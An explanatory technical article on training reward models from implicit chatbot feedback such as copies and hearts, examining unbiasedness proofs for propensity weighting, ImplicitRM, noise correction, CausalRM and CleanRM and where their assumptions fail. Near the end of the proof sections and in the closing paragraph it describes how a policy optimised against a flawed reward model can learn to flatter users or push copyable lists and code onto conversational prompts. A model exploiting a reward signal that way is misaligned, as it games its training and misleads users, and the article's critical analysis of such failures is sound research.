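# When unbiasedness guarantees for reward learning fail to deliver reliable reward models

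## What does it mean to learn a reward without bias?

A reward model is a learned function that scores a response to a prompt and stands in for human judgement during the training of a language model. Developers have mostly fitted reward models to ratings from paid annotators. A newer family of methods uses records of ordinary users' behaviour, such as copies, clicks and occasional thumbs-up. Much of this is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that the developer treats as a rating though the user didn't offer it as one. Users leave feedback on some kinds of response far more often than on others, so the logs are a skewed record of what people like. Some of the new methods come with a proof that their training loss is still unbiased, meaning that for any fixed reward model, the expected loss equals the loss that complete, correct labels would give.

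### The two stages of training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two main stages. The developer fits a reward model to human judgements, then optimises a policy against it. "Policy" here means the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the classic example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks up into pairs (nine responses give 36), and the reward model $r_\theta(x,y)$ minimises the average over pairs of

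$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores then estimates the log odds that a labeller prefers the first response.

In the second stage no human labels anything. The policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. If the reward model scores some kind of bad response too highly, the algorithm will push the policy towards that too. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving far from the starting point. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard objective, which for a single prompt $x$ comes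 to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more weight on responses that the starting model would rarely give. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to increase reward. Ouyang and colleagues added the term to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

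RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. According to Lambert, its role is to handle matters of style and preference that are hard to quantify. These have no answer key, so developers depend on the reward model for them.

### Why developers want the logs

Cost is the usual reason for replacing annotators, and it is the motivation given in *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues). *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, adds that annotators who follow written guidelines may not want what users want. Developers could ask users directly, but *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) points out that asking can disrupt the conversation. Logs of user interactions cost nothing extra to collect, and they are plentiful. According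 to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), serving models to users now takes more computing power than training them. Companies have already used this data. For example, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

Meta's project shows the problem with treating a lack of positive feedback as dislike. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can long-press a response to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues labelled responses with a heart 1 and all others 0, raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%, and fitted a reward model to a million examples. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts among real users. But the model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because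 people seldom give refusals a heart. A user who is content with an answer about tax law may not give one either, so a 0 can mean that the user did not like the response or that they liked it and did nothing. Han and colleagues treat the heart as a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction. The unbiased methods have a more ambitious aim, which is to estimate whether the user liked the response even when the user did nothing.

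### Notation and the ideal loss

Let $X$ be a prompt together with its response. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if the user liked the response and 0 if not, and let $T$ be 1 if the user gave feedback and 0 if not. The propensity $p(X)=\mathbb{P}(T=1\mid X)$ is the probability that the response draws feedback at all. These letters, apart from $p$, follow Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, whose method ImplicitRM is one of those with an unbiasedness proof. Write $f_\theta(X)$ for a reward model that outputs the probability of a like. Its loss on example $i$ is the cross-entropy

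$$\ell_i(\theta)=-Y_i^*\log f_\theta(X_i)-(1-Y_i^*)\log\big(1-f_\theta(X_i)\big),$$

so a liked response costs 0.11 if the model scores it at 0.9 and 2.30 if the model scores it at 0.1. The ideal loss is the average over all $N$ logged responses:

$$L_{\mathrm{ideal}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta).$$

Nobody can compute it, because $Y^*$ is missing wherever the user gave no feedback. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the developer at least sees $Y^*$ whenever $T=1$. With a copy button, a copy shows that the user liked the response, but a missing copy could mean dislike or inaction, so $T$ itself is hidden. The basic correction is easiest to see in the simpler case of thumbs.

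### Bias, variance and consistency

Suppose a log holds 100 responses, 50 to factual questions and 50 in casual chat. Each user independently leaves a thumbs rating with probability 0.5 after a factual answer and 0.1 after a chat reply. A fixed reward model has a loss of 0.2 on every factual answer and 0.8 on every chat reply, so its ideal loss is 0.5.

The obvious estimate is the average loss over the rated responses. On average, 25 factual answers and 5 chat replies are rated, which gives $(25\times0.2+5\times0.8)/30=0.30$. The *bias* of an estimate is its expected value minus the true value, here about $-0.2$. Its *variance* is its average squared distance from its expected value over repeated logs. Its *mean squared error* is its average squared distance from the true value, and equals the squared bias plus the variance. An estimate is *consistent* if it converges to the true value as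 the log grows. The plain average is not consistent, because with 10,000 responses it barely varies from log to log but is still 0.30.

Inverse propensity weighting divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, then divides the sum by all 100 responses, rated or not. A rated factual answer now counts $0.2/0.5=0.4$ and a rated chat reply $0.8/0.1=8$, so the expected estimate is $(25\times0.4+5\times8)/100=0.5$, which is unbiased. But each additional chat rating now raises the estimate by 0.08, and estimates from different logs have a standard deviation of 0.17.

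| Logged responses | Mean squared error, plain average | Mean squared error, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 0.04 | 0.058 |
| 100 | about 0.04 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 | about 0.04 | 0.0003 |

With 50 responses, the biased estimate is better, so an unbiased estimate is not necessarily more accurate. An estimate can also be consistent without being unbiased. Dividing the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$ introduces a small bias, but the result still converges to the truth and usually varies less.

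### The proof, and where it comes from

In general form the weighted loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{IPW}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{T_i}{p(X_i)}\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

The developer can compute it, since terms with an unseen label have $T_i=0$ and drop out. Now hold the prompts, responses, labels and $\theta$ fixed and treat only the $T_i$ as random:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_T\big[L_{\mathrm{IPW}}(\theta)\big]&=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{\mathbb{E}[T_i]}{p(X_i)}\,\ell_i(\theta)\\
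&=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{p(X_i)}{p(X_i)}\,\ell_i(\theta)\\
&=L_{\mathrm{ideal}}(\theta).
\end{aligned}$$

The proof requires $p(X_i)>0$ for every response, because no weight can make up for a kind of response that users never rate. It also requires $p(X_i)$ to be the true probability of feedback regardless of the label. If disappointed users are more likely than satisfied ones to rate the same response, no single $p(X)$ is correct for both groups, and the second line of the proof fails. Users do not have to act independently of one another for the proof to hold.

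Horvitz and Thompson (1952) developed this method in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* for surveys in which some units are more likely than others to be sampled. To estimate a population total, they sum $y_k/\pi_k$ over the sample, where $y_k$ is the value for unit $k$ and $\pi_k$ is its probability of selection. For example, a statistician who samples one in fifty small firms multiplies each sampled firm's value by fifty. The probabilities are known in this setting because the statistician chose them.

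Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, considered how to estimate the effect of a treatment when nobody chose the probabilities of receiving it. Each patient shows the outcome with the treatment or the outcome without it, never both, so the problem is in a sense one of missing data. They defined the propensity score as the probability of treatment given the observed covariates (the recorded facts about each patient). Adjusting for this score removes bias under a condition they called *strong ignorability*, which requires that, given the covariates, treatment is independent of both potential outcomes and has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If giving feedback replaces receiving the treatment and the label replaces the outcome, this condition becomes the pair of requirements above, except that a response that always draws feedback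 does no harm here. In a randomised trial the experimenter knows the score. Rosenbaum and Rubin note that in other studies it is almost always unknown, and the analyst has to estimate it with a model.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied the method to recommender systems, where people mostly rate the films they expected to enjoy. In one test, they took a table of film ratings in which every entry was known and revealed about 5% of it in a pattern that imitated real users, who leave few one-star ratings. They then scored two flawed sets of predictions. The first set turned some one-star ratings into fives, and the second turned the same number of four-star ratings into fives. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Over 50 random draws, the weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026. The plain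 averages were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the less accurate set appear much more accurate.

Schnabel and colleagues knew the propensities in that test because they had set them. They distinguish this *experimental* setting from the *observational* one, in which users choose what to rate and the developer must estimate $p$. Thumbs and copies in a chatbot are observational, so a chat log does not supply the known propensities that the three-line proof assumes. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) raises the same concern about the whole family of methods and lists evaluating propensities as an open problem in the field.

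### The reach of the theorem

Even with perfect propensities, the theorem guarantees only that $L_{\mathrm{IPW}}$ equals $L_{\mathrm{ideal}}$ on average for one fixed reward model. The average is over repeated logs with the same prompts, responses and labels, where the only thing that varies is whether users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at all.

Unbiasedness is a property of the estimation procedure over all possible logs, but a developer has only one log. In the example with 100 responses, the same unbiased estimator estimates the loss at 0.34 from a log with 25 factual ratings and 3 chat ratings, and at 0.74 from one with 8 chat ratings.

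Training also varies the reward model, searching for the one with the lowest estimated loss, and this favours models whose estimates happen to be too low. Suppose the example has a second reward model with a loss of 0.4 on every response, which makes it better than the first, whose true loss is 0.5. If 25 factual answers and 2 chat replies are rated, the estimates are 0.28 for the better model and 0.26 for the worse one, so training picks the worse one. Such a reversal happens in about one log in nine, even though both estimates are unbiased.

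A guarantee for the chosen model needs a further theorem, which Schnabel and colleagues prove separately. For a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models, losses between 0 and $\Delta$, and users who act independently, the chosen model $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$L_{\mathrm{ideal}}(\hat\theta)\le L_{\mathrm{IPW}}(\hat\theta)+\frac{\Delta}{N}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{H}|/\eta)}{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{1}{p(X_i)^2}}.$$

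Cross-entropy meets the condition on the losses only if the scores are bounded away from 0 and 1. For 1,000 candidates, $\Delta=1$ and 95% confidence, the added margin in the example is about 1.7 with 100 responses, which exceeds the maximum possible loss, and about 0.17 with 10,000 responses.

Both theorems concern an average over logged responses, which an earlier model wrote, and neither covers the new responses that the policy produces in the second stage of RLHF. Suppose one logged response in a thousand flatters the user, the users who received these responses disliked them, and the reward model scores all such responses at 0.95. This mistake adds 0.003 to the ideal loss and, on average, exactly the same amount to $L_{\mathrm{IPW}}$. A policy optimised against the same scores may learn to flatter in every reply. Its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best available policy,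 can be large even while the reward model's loss stays close to zero.

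## How do the proofs for user-feedback reward models work?

A log of copies doesn't record $T$ or the labels of uncopied responses, so inverse propensity weighting doesn't work on it directly. ImplicitRM, the method of Wang and colleagues, instead estimates the probability that the user liked each response, given whether they copied it, and trains the reward model on those estimates.

### Four hidden groups

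Write $Y_i=1$ if the user copied response $i$ and $Y_i=0$ if not. The method rests on one rule about how copies arise:

$$Y_i=Y_i^*\,T_i.$$

A user copies a response if they like it and are disposed to act, and otherwise does nothing. Here $T_i=1$ means that the user would copy the response if they liked it. This differs slightly from its meaning with thumbs, because when a user with $T_i=1$ dislikes a response, the log doesn't record their dislike. Every logged response belongs to one of four groups.

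| Group | Liked ($Y^*$) | Disposed to copy ($T$) | Copied ($Y$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-active (PA) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative-active (NA) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive-passive (PP) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative-passive (NP) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first group can be identified from the log. To divide the uncopied responses among the other three, ImplicitRM uses two small neural networks on top of a frozen language model, which turns each prompt and response into a vector. The reward model $f_\theta(X)$ estimates the probability of a like, and $g_\psi(X)$ estimates the propensity $p(X)$. Together they make up the stratification model, which assigns each example a probability of belonging to each group.

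The formulas come from Bayes' rule. If liking and disposition are independent given $X$, a copy has probability $f_\theta g_\psi$ and a missing copy $1-f_\theta g_\psi$. A copied response gets $\phi^{PA}=1$ and zero for the rest. For an uncopied one, $\phi^{PA}=0$ and

$$\phi^{NA}=\frac{(1-f_\theta)g_\psi+\varepsilon}{1-f_\theta g_\psi+3\varepsilon},\quad
\phi^{PP}=\frac{f_\theta(1-g_\psi)+\varepsilon}{1-f_\theta g_\psi+3\varepsilon},\quad
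\phi^{NP}=\frac{(1-f_\theta)(1-g_\psi)+\varepsilon}{1-f_\theta g_\psi+3\varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero but pulls the three probabilities slightly towards one third each. The calculations below omit $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the reward model scores a factual answer and a chat reply at 0.6 each, with propensities of 0.5 and 0.1. If the user doesn't copy the factual answer, the probability that they liked it falls to $0.3/0.7=0.43$. For the chat reply, it falls only to $0.54/0.94=0.57$, because users rarely copy chat even when they like it.

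### From the likelihood to two losses

Neither network has labels to learn from, since $Y^*$ and $T$ are both hidden. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the parameters that make the observed pattern of copies most probable, which means maximising the average of $\log \mathbb{P}(Y_i\mid X_i)$. They bring in the hidden variables by summing over the groups. For any distribution $q$ over the groups,

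$$\log \mathbb{P}(Y\mid X)=\log\sum_{Y^*,T} q\,\frac{\mathbb{P}(Y,Y^*,T\mid X)}{q}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log \mathbb{P}(Y,Y^*,T\mid X)\big]+H(q).$$

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the *evidence lower bound*. The entropy $H(q)$ measures how spread out $q$ is and does not affect the best parameters once $q$ is fixed. ImplicitRM sets $q$ to the group probabilities $\phi$, which makes the two sides equal at the current parameters.

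The joint probability then splits into three factors:

$$\mathbb{P}(Y,Y^*,T\mid X)=\mathbb{P}(Y\mid Y^*,T)\;\mathbb{P}(Y^*\mid X)\;\mathbb{P}(T\mid X).$$

The first equals 1 in every group that fits the observed $Y$, so its logarithm vanishes. The second involves only the reward model and the third only the propensity network, so each network gets a loss of its own. With $s_i=\phi_i^{PA}+\phi_i^{PP}$ for the estimated probability that the user liked response $i$, and $a_i=\phi_i^{PA}+\phi_i^{NA}$ for the estimated probability that they were disposed to copy, the losses are

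$$L_{\mathrm{pred}}(\theta)=-\frac1N\sum_i\big[s_i\log f_\theta(X_i)+(1-s_i)\log(1-f_\theta(X_i))\big],$$

$$L_{\mathrm{prop}}(\psi)=-\frac1N\sum_i\big[a_i\log g_\psi(X_i)+(1-a_i)\log(1-g_\psi(X_i))\big].$$

Both take the cross-entropy from the ideal loss and replace the true label with a *soft label* between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues adapted the bound from RecRec, a 2024 method for recommender systems.

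### One training step

Training alternates between guessing the groups and improving the networks. For each batch of examples, the algorithm

1. computes $f_\theta(X_i)$ and $g_\psi(X_i)$,
2. computes the four group probabilities from them,
3. freezes those probabilities, so that the next steps treat them as constants,
4. computes $L_{\mathrm{pred}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{prop}}$, and
5. moves $\theta$ and $\psi$ a small step in the direction that lowers each loss.

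Programmers call the third step stopping the gradients. The soft labels depend on the reward model's own scores, so without the freeze, the model could lower its loss by making its labels easier to predict. For instance, if it scored every uncopied response 0, their soft labels would all be 0 too, and the loss would be perfect. With the freeze, the uncopied factual answer has a score of 0.60 and a fixed label of 0.43, so the update lowers its score. The chat reply's label is 0.57, so its score hardly moves.

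This is a gradient version of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit models with hidden variables. Wang and colleagues call the original likelihood intractable, but with four groups it is easy to write down, and a short calculation shows that ImplicitRM in effect maximises it directly. For an uncopied response, the derivative of its term in $L_{\mathrm{pred}}$ with respect to the score is

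$$-\frac{s_i}{f_\theta}+\frac{1-s_i}{1-f_\theta}=\frac{g_\psi}{1-f_\theta g_\psi},$$

which is also the derivative of $-\log(1-f_\theta g_\psi)$, the negative log-probability of a missing copy. For a copied response both derivatives are $-1/f_\theta$. So each step fits the product $f_\theta g_\psi$ to the observed copies, and whether that also settles the two factors depends on what the logs can reveal.

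### The unbiasedness proof

The central theorem concerns $L_{\mathrm{pred}}$. If the estimated group probabilities equal the true posterior probabilities, it is an unbiased estimator of $L_{\mathrm{ideal}}$.

Take one example and hold $\theta$ fixed. The premise enters immediately, to replace the estimated soft label with a true probability:

$$s_i=\mathbb{P}(Y_i^*=1\mid Y_i,X_i)\qquad\text{(premise)}.$$

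Now average over whether the user copies the response. By the law of total expectation,

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i\mid X_i]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{P}(Y_i^*=1\mid Y_i,X_i)\mid X_i\big]=\mathbb{P}(Y_i^*=1\mid X_i).$$

The loss is linear in $s_i$, so its expectation is

$$-\mathbb{P}(Y_i^*=1\mid X_i)\log f_\theta(X_i)-\mathbb{P}(Y_i^*=0\mid X_i)\log(1-f_\theta(X_i))=\mathbb{E}[\ell_i(\theta)\mid X_i].$$

Averaging over examples completes the proof. If the true values for the factual answer are 0.6 and 0.5, users copy it 30% of the time, which gives a label of 1, and don't copy it 70% of the time, which gives a label of 0.43. The average label is $0.3+0.7\times0.43=0.6$, which matches the first true value.

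The steps after the first line hold for any probability distribution, so the theorem depends entirely on its premise, which is very strong. ImplicitRM computes the group probabilities from $f_\theta$ and $g_\psi$, and the formulas give $\phi^{PP}/\phi^{NP}=f_\theta/(1-f_\theta)$. If these two probabilities are correct, then so is $f_\theta$. The premise therefore holds only if the reward model that produced the soft labels already predicts likes correctly. The theorem shows that a correct model produces labels that don't bias the next update, but not that training gets from a wrong model to a correct one.

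Suppose that early in training the reward model scores the factual answer at 0.3, while the propensity is correctly estimated as 0.5. The soft label for a missing copy is then $0.15/0.85=0.18$, and the average soft label is 0.42. This is too low, so the loss is biased, but it is higher than 0.3, so the update moves the score in the right direction. With the propensity held at its true value, repeated updates bring the score to 0.6. If $g_\psi$ is wrong as well, the proof does not establish where training ends.

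The result is also weaker in one respect than the one for inverse propensity weighting, whose proof held each user's actual label fixed and recovered the loss for those labels. ImplicitRM's soft labels are right only on average over users who like the response and users who don't. For the factual answer, the expected soft label is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.43=0.71$ instead of 1 for a user who likes it, and 0.43 instead of 0 for a user who dislikes it. So the last line of the proof gives the expected value of $L_{\mathrm{ideal}}$, not its value for the users in the log. With a large log this makes little difference.

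More importantly, the theorem has no condition like $p(X)>0$. It assumes the correct probability of a like is given, even for a kind of response that nobody ever copies. The algorithm isn't given this probability. When $g_\psi=0$, the soft label of an uncopied response equals its current score, so the derivative above is zero and the score stays at whatever the network happened to output.

### The other assumptions

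The rule $Y=Y^*T$ implies that a copy always means approval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give misclicks as an exception. A user might also copy an answer to show a colleague how bad it is. ImplicitRM gives every copied response a soft label of exactly 1, so it cannot discount such cases.

The derivation also assumes that $T$ is independent of $Y^*$ given $X$. Since $X$ contains only the prompt and the response, anything about the user that affects both liking and copying violates this. Programmers may like code answers more than other people do and also copy more of them. Surprisingly, this does little harm here. Nobody copies a response they dislike, so the value of $T$ among dissatisfied users has no effect on the data. If $a$ is the share of satisfied users who copy and $m$ the share of users who are satisfied, the probability that a missing copy hides a like is

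$$\frac{m(1-a)}{1-ma},$$

with or without independence. The soft labels are right as long as $g_\psi$ equals $a$. The trouble would come if a developer measured the disposition to copy across all users, satisfied or not, and plugged that in. In their own simulated data, Wang and colleagues made users who liked a response twice as likely to be "active" as users who didn't, which breaks the independence assumption but, for this reason, not the soft labels. With thumbs the assumption is indispensable, because dissatisfied users leave visible ratings too.

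### Correcting for wrong labels

If some copies are mistakes, the developer needs a different kind of correction. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues worked out the standard one in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). In their setup, the learner sees a label $\tilde Y$ for every example, but some labels have been flipped at random. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a true 1 appears as a 0, and $\nu$ the probability that a true 0 appears as a 1. The paper assumes that both rates are known and add up to less than 1.

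For a given response, let $\ell_1$ be the reward model's loss if the true label is 1 and $\ell_0$ its loss if the true label is 0. The aim is to find replacement losses $\tilde\ell_1$ and $\tilde\ell_0$, to use when the observed label is 1 or 0, whose average over the flips equals the true loss. This gives one equation for each true label:

$$\begin{aligned}(1-\mu)\,\tilde\ell_1+\mu\,\tilde\ell_0&=\ell_1,\\ \nu\,\tilde\ell_1+(1-\nu)\,\tilde\ell_0&=\ell_0.\end{aligned}$$

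To solve for $\tilde\ell_1$, multiply the upper equation by $1-\nu$ and the lower by $\mu$, then subtract. The coefficient of $\tilde\ell_1$ becomes $(1-\mu)(1-\nu)-\mu\nu=1-\mu-\nu$, so

$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-\nu)\ell_1-\mu\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu},\qquad \tilde\ell_0=\frac{(1-\mu)\ell_0-\nu\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

The corrected loss is unbiased for each true label separately, which is a stronger result than ImplicitRM's. The proof requires knowing the flip rates, but it doesn't require the reward model to be accurate. According to *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), most if not all existing methods needed to know these rates, which made the methods hard to apply in practice. Natarajan and colleagues tuned the rates by cross-validation in their experiments.

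### The price in variance

The division by $1-\mu-\nu$ is what makes the correction expensive. Subtracting the two formulas gives

$$\tilde\ell_0-\tilde\ell_1=\frac{\ell_0-\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu},$$

so the correction stretches the gap between the two possible losses by $1/(1-\mu-\nu)$. If 20% of labels flip each way, the factor is $1/0.6=1.67$. At 40% each way it is $1/0.2=5$, and at 50% the labels are pure noise and no correction exists. Here is the effect on a response that the user liked and the model scores at 0.9, for a true loss of 0.11.

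| Flips each way | Factor | Loss if observed label is 1 | Loss if observed label is 0 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.25 | −0.17 | 2.58 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 1.67 | −0.63 | 3.04 | 1.46 |
| 40% | 5 | −4.29 | 6.70 | 5.38 |

The average loss is 0.11 in every row, but a developer with a 40% flip rate needs 13.5 times as many labels as one with a 20% flip rate to estimate that loss equally precisely.

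Because of the negative numbers, the corrected loss can fall below zero, as *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) notes in extending the correction to more than two labels. With cross-entropy, the corrected loss has no lower bound. As the score of a response with an observed label of 1 approaches 1, $\ell_0$ grows without limit and $\tilde\ell_1$ goes to minus infinity. A network flexible enough to memorise its training labels can therefore keep lowering its loss indefinitely by becoming more certain of them, including the wrong ones. The lemma of Natarajan and colleagues covers only bounded losses, so a developer who uses cross-entropy has to keep scores away from 0 and 1.

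Natarajan and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the true loss of the model that training selects exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most a margin that shrinks with more data. One term of the margin is proportional to the maximum rate at which the corrected loss changes with the score, which can be up to $2/(1-\mu-\nu)$ times the rate for the original loss. Heavy noise therefore weakens this guarantee too.

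The copy log itself fits into this framework. Natarajan and colleagues point out that learning from positive and unlabelled examples is a case of label noise. If a copy always means approval, then $\nu=0$ and a liked response appears as a 0 with probability $\mu=1-p(X)$. The formulas become $\tilde\ell_0=\ell_0$ and

$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{\ell_1-(1-p(X))\,\ell_0}{p(X)}.$$

This loss needs only a correct propensity to be unbiased, whereas ImplicitRM's proof also assumes a correct reward model. But for a copied chat reply with a propensity of 0.1 and a score of 0.9, the corrected loss is −19.7, while ImplicitRM gives the reply a soft label of 1 and a loss of 0.11. ImplicitRM's updates are much less erratic because it fills in the missing labels with its own predictions instead of giving large weights to the few copied replies.

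### Weights and label correction together

CausalRM, which Wang and colleagues released in March 2026, addresses both problems. Seven of its ten authors also worked on ImplicitRM. CausalRM assumes that clicks, copies and upvotes contain errors, and that users give feedback mainly on responses they feel strongly about. Its noise-aware loss explicitly models how these errors arise and is provably equivalent to the original loss without noise. Propensity weights then correct for the selective feedback.

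Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, had already combined these two ingredients for recommender systems, and three of them are also authors of CausalRM. Their work shows how such a proof goes. In the notation used here, their weighted estimator is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\frac{T_i}{p(X_i)}\,\tilde\ell_{\tilde Y_i}(X_i),$$

where $T_i$ again marks a visible rating and $\tilde\ell_{\tilde Y_i}$ is the corrected loss for the label the user gave. Averaging over who leaves a rating cancels the propensity, as in the proof for thumbs. Averaging over the flips turns the corrected loss into the true one. Both the propensities and the flip rates have to be correct, and the rates must describe the ratings that users actually leave, since careless users may rate more often than others.

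The two effects multiply. For a chat reply with a propensity of 0.1, a 20% flip rate in each direction widens the gap between the possible losses by a factor of $10\times1.67=16.7$, and a 40% flip rate widens it by a factor of 50.

A weight that depends on $X$ alone can also only partly address the behaviour that CausalRM is meant to correct. It can adjust for responses that most people feel strongly about, but not for angry users rating a response that contented users leave unrated.

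Li and colleagues also calculate the bias that results from assuming the wrong flip rates. Suppose a developer assumes that 20% of labels flip in each direction, but satisfied users give the wrong label 30% of the time. The expected corrected loss for a liked response becomes $0.83\,\ell_1+0.17\,\ell_0$. At a score of 0.9, this loss is 0.47 instead of 0.11, so the developer would penalise the model for a good prediction. To estimate the rates from data, Li and colleagues assume that some examples are certain to be liked and others certain to be disliked.

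### Flip rates that vary between responses

A single pair of flip rates is hard to believe for a chatbot, because people agree about some responses more than others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and gets a response that says 2 PM. Almost everyone will agree that this is wrong, but people will disagree when one response offers practical help and another offers sympathy. CleanRM therefore uses separate rates $\mu(X)$ and $\nu(X)$ for each response. These rates replace the constants in the two equations and their solution, which otherwise stay the same, and the loss is unbiased if every rate is correct. However, the method treats disagreement as error around one true preference, and people who prefer sympathy may not be making a mistake.

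Pan and colleagues say that noisy feedback alone generally can't determine these rates, so they add a small set of clean labels, for instance from expert audits. In their experiments it made up 5% of the training data. A network proposes rates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ for each noisy example, and the algorithm converts the observed label into a *recovered preference*,

$$\frac{\tilde Y-\hat\nu(X)}{1-\hat\mu(X)-\hat\nu(X)},$$

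which averages 1 for liked responses and 0 for disliked ones if the rates are right. It then uses *optimal transport*, a method that pairs up two sets of points at the lowest total cost, to compare the recovered preferences with the clean labels. A pair costs more if the labels differ or if the texts are dissimilar. Training adjusts the proposed rates to lower this cost, then fixes them and fits the reward model with the corrected loss.

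A separate theorem shows that the estimated rates converge to the true ones, assuming that the recovered preferences come to match the true preferences for almost every response and that each response has both liked and disliked examples close to it. These conditions are hard to meet when the clean set is small and the flip rates can differ from one response to the next.

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it concludes |
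|---|---|---|
| ImplicitRM: likelihood bound | Users copy only what they like; $T$ is independent of $Y^*$ given $X$ | The evidence lower bound never exceeds the log-likelihood of the observed copies |
| ImplicitRM: unbiasedness | The estimated group probabilities equal the true posteriors | For a fixed reward model, the expected loss equals the expected ideal loss |
| Flip correction: unbiasedness | A bounded loss; known flip rates that depend only on the true label and sum to less than 1 | The expected corrected loss equals the true loss for each label |
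| Flip correction: selected model | The same, plus independent examples and a limit on how fast the loss changes | With high probability, the selected model is close to the best in its class, within a margin that grows with the noise |
| Propensity weights with flip correction | Correct, positive propensities and correct flip rates | The expected weighted loss equals the ideal loss |
| CausalRM: noise-aware loss | An explicit model of how feedback errors arise | The loss is equivalent to the original loss without noise |
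| CleanRM: recovery of flip rates | Recovered preferences match true ones; liked and disliked examples exist near each response | The estimated rates converge to the true rates |
| CleanRM: unbiasedness | The true flip rates for every response, summing to less than 1 | For a fixed reward model, the expected corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels |

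## Can the logs show whether the feedback model is right?

All of these theorems assume some model of user behaviour. ImplicitRM's proof requires correct probabilities of liking and of copying, but a log of copies determines only their product, so it can't confirm that either probability is correct.

Let $r(X)$ be the share of users who like a response, $p(X)$ the share of those satisfied users who copy it, and $c(X)$ the share of all users who copy it. If nobody copies a response they dislike, then

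$$c(X)=r(X)\,p(X).$$

Statisticians call such records *positive and unlabelled* data, because a copy marks a positive example and the rest of the log mixes positives with negatives. The identity is standard in research on such data, and *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) includes a short proof. As the log grows, the developer can estimate $c(X)$ more precisely. But the log records only whether the user copied each response, so it provides no other information about $r(X)$ or $p(X)$.

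Suppose users copy 40% of knowledge answers and 4% of chat replies. Suppose also that they like 80% of the knowledge answers and copy half of the ones they like. The low rate for chat has at least two possible explanations. Users may like chat replies just as often but seldom have a reason to copy them (the *habit* explanation). Or they may still copy half of the replies they like, but like very few chat replies (the *quality* explanation).

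| | Knowledge answers | Chat replies, habit | Chat replies, quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who like them, $r$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Satisfied users who copy, $p$ | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Copy rate, $c$ | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Chance that a user liked an uncopied response | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

Both explanations give every possible log exactly the same probability, so a developer can't choose between them in the usual ways, by collecting more data or testing their predictions on held-out data. In statistical terms, $r(X)$ is not *identifiable*, meaning that the distribution of the observed data doesn't determine it. Wang and colleagues rely on the habit explanation when they motivate ImplicitRM with users who rarely copy open-ended dialogue whether or not it satisfies them. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from general knowledge about chatbot users and not from a copy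 log.

The choice of explanation matters because a policy controls its answers, though not its prompts. If the habit explanation is true but the reward model has learned the quality explanation, training will push the policy to answer conversational prompts with lists, code and other things that people copy.

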